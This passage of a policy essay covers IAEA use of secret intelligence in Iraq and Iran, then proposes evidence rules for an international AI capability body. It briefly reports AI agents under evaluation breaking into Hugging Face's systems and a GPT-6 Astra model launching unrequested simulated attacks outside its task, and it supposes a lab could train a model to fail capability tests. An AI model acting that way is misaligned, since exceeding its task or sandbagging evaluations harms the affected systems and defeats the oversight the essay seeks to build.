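| Outcome | Lead-only rule | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| Request for explanations | Secret information is enough | Secret information is enough, if the request is specific enough to answer |
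| Inspection | Secret information is enough, if the state already has a duty to admit inspectors | Secret information can justify a short visit; longer or more intrusive access requires showing the state more |
| Penalty | Only evidence that the state can see and answer counts | A mild or temporary penalty may rest partly on secret evidence; a severe one requires showing nearly all of it |

Inspections are hard to reconcile with the lead-only rule, because an order to open a factory to inspectors is also binding. Defenders of the rule can reply that the state accepted inspections when it joined the treaty, and that the secret tip only determines which sites the inspectors choose. This reply works if the treaty lets inspectors go anywhere, but not if they must first show good reason to suspect a site, because the tip is then part of the evidence for a binding demand.

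The sliding scale avoids this difficulty but is harder to apply. Nobody can easily say whether a two-page summary of a 40-page file contains a tenth of the evidence or most of it. The provider also decides what to release, so it can obtain a heavier penalty by releasing only the incriminating half of its file.

### Site tips in Iraq

UN inspectors worked in Iraq for about four months before the American-led invasion of March 2003. They carried out more than 730 inspections at 411 sites (Aita, 2003, *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*). Intelligence services had suggested some of these sites.

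Blix has said that his inspectors checked about three dozen sites where British and American intelligence expected to find banned weapons, according to the Associated Press (2010). They found no such weapons. "Only in three cases did we find anything", he told reporters shortly before he retired, adding that those finds "did not relate to weapons of mass destruction" (Los Angeles Times (2003)). He later listed the finds, in an account published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, as a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads. Blix presumably meant that none of the tips led to an actual weapon, since documents about enriching uranium and warheads designed for chemicals do have some relation to such weapons.

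Britain gave the inspectors leads on 19 sites, based on about 30 pieces of intelligence. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the war, the inspectors visited seven of those sites, partly examined another and surveyed one more with ground-penetrating radar. That left ten sites unchecked, so a defender of British intelligence could say the inspectors had missed the best ones.

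Blix thought the unsuccessful visits were useful too, because they helped to show that banned items were absent. At some sites, inspectors found conventional weapons instead. Blix told the Security Council that Iraq was moving such weapons around the country, so their presence at a site did not necessarily mean that it had held banned ones (Iraq Inquiry). Failed tips also help inspectors judge the source. If a service is wrong about dozens of sites, they have reason to doubt its next tip.

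But even hundreds of inspections could not prove that Iraq had no hidden weapons. According to an account from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the inspectors still could not exclude the possibility in March 2003. The account's author ruled out hidden weapons only at the end of May, after the occupying powers had questioned many scientists, administrators and soldiers and offered rewards for tips, but had received no leads to weapons stores.

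Both views would have allowed the visits, because the Security Council had already required Iraq to let inspectors go where they wanted. But both would have ruled out a binding finding that Iraq possessed the weapons, because Iraq could not examine the intelligence and the inspectors could not confirm it.

The case also shows why evidence should not be measured by how much of it a government displays. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, had publicly presented American material to the Security Council on 5 February, but the weapons stocks he described did not exist. A sliding scale should therefore give credit only for evidence that inspectors or the accused can test.

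Supporters of the war argued that waiting was dangerous. Tony Blair, who was British prime minister during the invasion, told the inquiry in 2010 that invading was right even if there was only a "possibility" that Saddam Hussein could develop such weapons, the Associated Press reported. If a possibility is enough, the quality of the evidence hardly matters, because inspectors can almost never rule one out. Blix had disputed the need for urgency in 2003. He thought the inspectors' presence could have contained the threat while they established whether Iraq had such weapons (Los Angeles Times).

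### The documents on Iran

In 2005 the IAEA learned that a member state had obtained a collection of documents, which ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, videos and engineering drawings. They appeared to describe Iranian work on a uranium compound, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile to let it carry a new payload. Agence France-Presse reported that the material allegedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Tehran.

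The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes how the agency checked the documents. Its staff met the member state several times, asked about the forensic tests the state had run on them, and sought more information about its sources. More than ten states supplied other material, including records of purchases, travel and payments. The agency also used satellite images, publications and its own inspections. It interviewed people who had taken part in the work, including a leading member of the smuggling network that had helped Iran enrich uranium. It confirmed through three separate routes that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, and one of those routes was the expert himself. The agency judged the information to be "overall, credible".

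These checks were much better than counting the governments that agreed. Still, the agency said it had asked about the provider's forensic tests and did not mention any of its own. It called its sources independent, but some of the ten states may have shared intelligence with one another.

Iran saw part of the collection. The agency received permission to show Iran the material only on 15 February 2008, days before its next report was due, and Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, complained that this left no time to reply (Agence France-Presse). In May Iran submitted a 117-page response. Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations, but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated", focusing on faults of form and format. Soltanieh said in a letter that the agency had provided no genuine documents and that the matter was closed (International Business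 Times, *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*).

The agency partly agreed with him. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) maintained that Iran had seen enough to give substantive answers. But in the same report Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, urged the providers to let the agency share more, including copies and if possible originals, because the restrictions made progress difficult.

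Iran was still making this objection four years later, in a note reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013). Iran called it illogical to make an allegation without producing the evidence for it, and accused the agency of using intelligence from hostile states "without any authenticity verification". In making that accusation, Iran ignored the checks described in 2011, though it had no way to examine an original for signs of forgery. While Iran wanted its accusers to release their secret information, it complained in the same note that the agency had published confidential details of Iran's centrifuges.

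Missing originals do not explain all of Iran's silence. For example, the agency had asked why Iran needed detonators that could fire almost simultaneously, which are useful in a nuclear bomb but have a few other uses. Iran could have answered from its own files, but by 2011 it had not done so.

The 2011 report ended with a request that Iran clarify these matters without delay. Both views would support this use of partly secret documents. But the request had legal force because the Security Council had already ordered Iran to cooperate and provide access to sites, people and documents.

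### What the final assessment found

In July 2015 the agency and Iran agreed on a timetable for settling the remaining questions. Iran sent written explanations in August, the agency replied with questions in September, and experts from both sides then met in Iran. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports the results.

Other evidence supported some of the secret information. The documents described workshops that had made model missile parts. Inspectors visited two of the workshops and found that their features matched the description. Iran also confirmed much of what the agency had learned about the organisations involved.

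The agency found problems with other parts. It decided that one sign of work on a neutron source, a component that starts the nuclear reaction, was weaker evidence than it had thought. It also found that the process for making the uranium compound was technically flawed and worse than methods Iran already used openly.

Information from member states indicated that Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosive tests at the Parchin military complex in 2000. The agency asked for access in February 2012. Satellite images then showed Iran covering and altering the building, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. When inspectors entered in September 2015, the chamber was not there. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for explosives, but samples contained no trace of such chemicals. New satellite images supported the earlier indications of a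 large cylinder at the site in 2000. So the inspectors had good evidence against Iran's explanation but could not confirm what the chamber had been for.

The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. The activities had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. In 2011 the agency had thought some work might still be going on, but it now found no credible indications of any after 2009.

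Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* criticizes the IAEA's assessment for merely repeating the 2011 evidence on most of the 12 issues. The IAEA acknowledged that it had received nothing new on several of them, including preparations for a nuclear test. On those issues, outsiders still had to trust documents that Iran called forgeries.

### When a penalty could follow

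The agency's board adopted a resolution on the assessment that December. The assessment led to no new penalty, because the nuclear deal was about to lift UN sanctions on Iran. But we can still ask what penalty the evidence could have supported.

Under the lead-only rule, the withheld documents would not count. The remaining evidence would include Iran's admissions, the detonators, the two workshops, and the samples and images from Parchin. It shows that Iran had equipment suitable for weapons work and gave an unconvincing account of one building. It probably does not prove that Iran had a project to design a warhead, since detonators and workshops have other uses.

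The rule would still have allowed penalties for breaches that inspectors could observe. In 2003 and 2004 the agency confirmed that Iran had used nuclear material without declaring it, and its inspectors could later see that Iran was still enriching uranium after the Security Council told it to stop. A body could also punish a state for shutting inspectors out, since both sides know whether the state let them in.

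Secret information can still lead to a penalty, though, if the agency relies on it to request access and the state is penalized for refusing. Iran later refused the agency access to two locations, which it described as a farm and a desert. According to Crisis Group, Iran's representative said that the requests relied on information that was neither public nor verifiable, and warned of an "endless process" of checking fabricated allegations. A rival can use false tips to look inside a state's military bases if the state must open any site the rival names or face a penalty. But a state that may refuse whenever the tip is secret can hide a weapon in any place that only an informant knows about.

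On a sliding scale, showing Iran some of the documents could have been enough to support a milder, reversible measure in 2011, such as a temporary ban on selling it high-speed detonator equipment. The later inspections give the sliding scale some support, because they confirmed parts of the collection. But they also led the agency to retreat on other points, so a permanent penalty imposed in 2011 might have rested on claims that the agency later considered weak. Neither view could justify a severe penalty that depended on the pages Iran had not seen.

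Both approaches also assume that inspectors can eventually get in. In June 2026 the agency still lacked access to Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, according to Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* (2026). Under the lead-only rule, the agency could use intelligence about those sites to ask questions but could not investigate the leads on site. The sliding scale might allow a limited penalty in the meantime if the intelligence providers were willing to show Iran enough of what they knew.

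## What the rules would mean for an international AI capability body

The IAEA has trained inspectors for disputes about uranium, and treaties require states to admit them. In late 2026, no international body had comparable powers over AI, and none could rule that a particular system had reached a capability that would trigger agreed consequences.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 independent experts, in August 2025. The panel's first thematic brief concerned an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief finds that stopping this attack does not show that humans can reliably control such agents.

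The panel publishes assessments, and its standard for including a finding would not suit an accusation against one laboratory. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said it required broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026), which scientists cannot reach on a confidential tip that most of them will never see. The panel's preliminary report called the institutions for independent capability assessment "embryonic" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*).

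National testing institutes have more of the skills that a capability body would need. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI 2026). The network has held three joint exercises to improve its members' test methods, the third on AI agents (UK AISI 2026). In July 2026 it also published a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES 2026).

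This work covers shared methods and gives no member the power to judge another member's companies. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, says the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. That is reasonable for a national delegation but would not be for the staff of a capability body.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue.

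In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China alert channel would let either country promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as "proposed" on 12 November.

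Each country would mainly use such a channel to warn the other about its own accidents, which is easier to arrange than reporting accusations against the other side. The two governments would still have to agree on which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

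A body with compulsory powers seems further away. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration after their first three-way summit. The text in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) stresses the consent of states and warns the ICC and similar bodies not to abuse their powers. The declaration does not concern AI, but China and the United States, whose companies build nearly all the leading models, would probably raise the same objection to a capability body.

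### What the treaty drafts provide

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects such AI to cause a catastrophe if anyone builds it with current methods. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

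The draft relies heavily on government intelligence and whistleblower reports, and it creates a division to receive both. If there is "credible information" about forbidden work, an Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A state can also complain directly to another, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

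The articles on intelligence, disputes and enforcement do not specify what makes information credible, whether it needs corroboration, or how much of it the accused state may see. In a dispute, the Council provides "appropriate information", a term the draft does not define.

The draft's promises of secrecy also conflict with its requirements for sharing information. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition's technical body could adopt the originator principle, but another paragraph requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If an engineer at a Chinese laboratory reported a violation to the body, the Chinese government would receive the report. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's rule that the body may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary.

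The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can order an inspection only if both agree, so each could block an inspection of its own laboratories. A state that lost patience could use the draft's "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. It would need "credible evidence" and would have to publish its purpose and its targets, but not the evidence. The Council would review the attack afterwards. This reverses the sliding scale for binding findings, because a state could bomb a data centre on evidence that only it had seen.

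The draft mainly limits computing power rather than capabilities. It bans training runs above 10^24 calculations because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, also limits computing power. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a treaty that comes closer to a capability body. A network of national institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

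### A tip about one laboratory

Suppose a treaty forbids any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A capability body tests each model on 20 networks, and a model that breaks into at least ten is over the threshold. A government tells the body in confidence that a laboratory in another country, the host state, has trained such a model. The government's source is an engineer who copied a page of the laboratory's own test results, which record that the model broke into 14 of 20 similar networks. Only four people have seen the page.

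If the provider allows its information to be used only as a lead, the body can look for other evidence, as prosecutors did under the ICTY's Rule 70(B). Training leaves physical traces. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to train a model with 10^22 calculations. At that rate, a run of 10^24 would take 1,600 chips about a week. Investigators might find evidence of such a run in electricity records or chip purchases, but these would not show what the model can do.

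For that, the body has to test the model. If inspectors ask the laboratory for this model alone, the laboratory's managers will suspect those four people. The body could instead call in the newest models from several laboratories in the same month. If this model breaks into 12 of the body's networks while experts from the host state watch, the body can base its finding on the test without mentioning the page.

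The provider might also send an intelligence officer to explain the page in a closed hearing, on condition that nobody asks about other reports on the laboratory. ICTY judges accepted limits of this kind on General Clark's testimony in 2003, but other judges at the tribunal refused such limits in 2007. The host state would want to ask whether the same service had previously reported a much lower score. The body could still hear the officer on those terms before deciding on an inspection, because a mistake at that stage would only inconvenience the laboratory and take up some of its time. Before imposing a penalty, it should insist that he hear each question and refuse them one at a time, so that its members know what he will not discuss.

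If the host state refuses to hand over the model because its army uses it, the refusal is weak evidence of a violation, since a state would protect a military model whether or not it was over the threshold. The ICJ drew no inference when Britain withheld its naval orders in the *Corfu Channel* case. If the state also refuses a narrower request, that is stronger evidence, because fewer innocent explanations remain. For example, the body could offer to bring its test networks to the laboratory, run the test on the laboratory's computers, and take away only the number of successes.

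If the treaty guarantees access, the body can penalize a host state simply for refusing it. The penalty has to matter to that state, though. The ICC referred Kenya to its member states for failing to hand over records, but the referral did not revive the case against Kenyatta. A cap on inspections would limit the damage from false tips. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

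The provider's file might contain evidence against the claim, such as an email in which one of the laboratory's testers says he gave the model a password for nine of the 14 networks. The model would then have certainly succeeded on its own in only five. In the Lubanga case, ICC judges halted the trial because the prosecutor held exculpatory documents that he could not show even to them. A capability body can avoid this problem by refusing any file that its reviewers may not read in full.

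If the provider then forbids the body to release the email, the reviewers can still tell the host state that the testers helped with some of the successes, and the laboratory can look for the details in its own records. But if the provider removes the email before sending the file, the reviewers will not know that anything is missing, and only a new test would reveal the mistake.

The host state will also demand a chance to reply. If the body quotes the score, it may expose the engineer. If it says only that a laboratory has broken the treaty, the state can do little but deny it. The body could instead name the laboratory, the capability, and the three-month period in which training ended. The host state could then produce training records or offer the model for testing. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of five days, which may be enough to offer a test but not to search a large company's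 files. The body should publish the reply with its finding, because Rwanda's rebuttal in 2012 appeared only after donors had begun to suspend aid.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

A capability body that has access to a model can repeat its test as often as either side wants, with different examiners, whereas a court cannot repeat the Hariri bombing to see who was holding the phones. Such a body needs secret information mainly to decide which model to test. Without access to the model, it is in much the same position as a court and has to judge from documents and witnesses.

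The body must also be sure it has the right model. A laboratory could hand over an older version, or train the model to fail the test. As a safeguard, the laboratory could deposit a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file, when training ends. If anyone later altered the file, the code would no longer match. This would not help with a model the laboratory never registered. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap, because its testing provisions cover only models from training that a state has declared.

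A low score is less conclusive than a high one. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting an old model might make it perform much better. A model that passes this year may therefore need another test next year, even if nobody has changed it.

Scores also depend on how the tester measures them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If a treaty had set the limit at nine hours, a model that measured ten hours in February could have measured eight in April and fallen within the limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that measurements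 above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, so an international body could not have used them to enforce a 20-hour limit.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so a government that tested it could honestly report a much lower figure.

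A state's score alone is weak evidence. The body also needs a record of every attempt, including the model's version, the tools it had, the time allowed and any help it received. These details would serve the same purpose as the phone records in the Hariri case.

But a capability body cannot always share such records, even if the provider agrees. In most of the court cases, secrecy protected a source or a method of collection, whereas a record of an AI system breaking into a network is dangerous in itself, because a reader could copy the attack. The test networks have to stay secret too. The host state's experts might examine the records in a secure room, while the public sees the test's method and result but not the steps of the attack.

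The accuser will also often be a competitor. About 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15 percent is in China, according to UN panel figures reported in The Indian Express. Many other countries cannot evaluate the most advanced systems independently (The National), so few governments could independently corroborate an accusation. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, said that China sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Washington would probably view a Chinese accusation with the same suspicion.

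Finally, AI capabilities change faster than courts work. The Lubanga stay lasted 158 days. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that the length of task AI models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. That estimate predates the March correction, so the true pace may be somewhat slower. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

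At these rates, if the best models could complete four-hour tasks when a dispute began, new ones could complete tasks of roughly nine to fourteen hours by the end of a similar delay. Even if the laboratory stops improving the accused model, several other laboratories may pass the same threshold while the body waits for a provider's consent.

### Rules for intake, corroboration and reply

The following rules combine the practice of courts and panels with inferences from the problems above.

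| Stage | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Settle the terms of secrecy before accepting a file, and refuse a file that the body's reviewers may not read in full | Precedent: the ICC's October 2008 judgment in the Lubanga case, extended here to every file |
| Intake | Give the file to no government without the provider's consent, including governments that oversee the body | Precedent: Rule 70(B) and the originator principle |
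| Intake | Ask the provider whether it collected the information itself, and when | Inference |
| Intake | Treat a test score as a lead unless the provider supplies the full record of the test | Inference, from the phone records in the Hariri case |
| Corroboration | Have at least two experts check the documents independently, and search for evidence against the claim | Precedent: the UN experts on Congo |
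| Corroboration | Count reports from allied governments as one report unless they show that they collected the information separately | Inference |
| Corroboration | Use secret information to choose what to ask and inspect; base any lasting penalty on evidence that the host state can examine | Partly precedent: Rule 70(B) and Blix's rule for his reports; the limit on penalties is an inference |
| Corroboration | Draw a conclusion from a refusal only after offering a test that protects the host state's secrets | Inference |
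| Reply | Send the host state a written allegation specific enough to disprove, with a deadline, before publishing anything | Precedent: the 2006 standards for UN panels; the required detail is an inference |
| Reply | Let an independent official read the secret file and question the laboratory | Precedent: the Ombudsperson |
| Reply | Show the host state that official's report, with secrets removed, before the decision | Inference |
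| Reply | Let the host state demand a second test with its own experts present | Inference |

The rule against sharing files with member governments would be among the hardest to negotiate, because the United States and China would pay for much of the body's work and would want to see its files. Scher and colleagues propose giving both countries everything, since they believe each will insist on checking compliance for itself. But an engineer will not report a violation if his own government will read the report, and smaller states have little reason to share intelligence in confidence with a body that will pass it to two great powers. The two governments could instead receive the body's test results and inspection reports, and ask whoever supplied any other information to share it with them.

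None of these rules would work quickly enough if the body received a tip that the laboratory would release the model the next day. The body would need an emergency order to stop the release while it arranged a test. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, urgent changes to the limits on AI development expire after thirty days unless the Council approves them, and an emergency order could expire in the same way. But a host state could refuse the test and wait for the order to expire, so the thirty days should start only when the inspectors receive the model.
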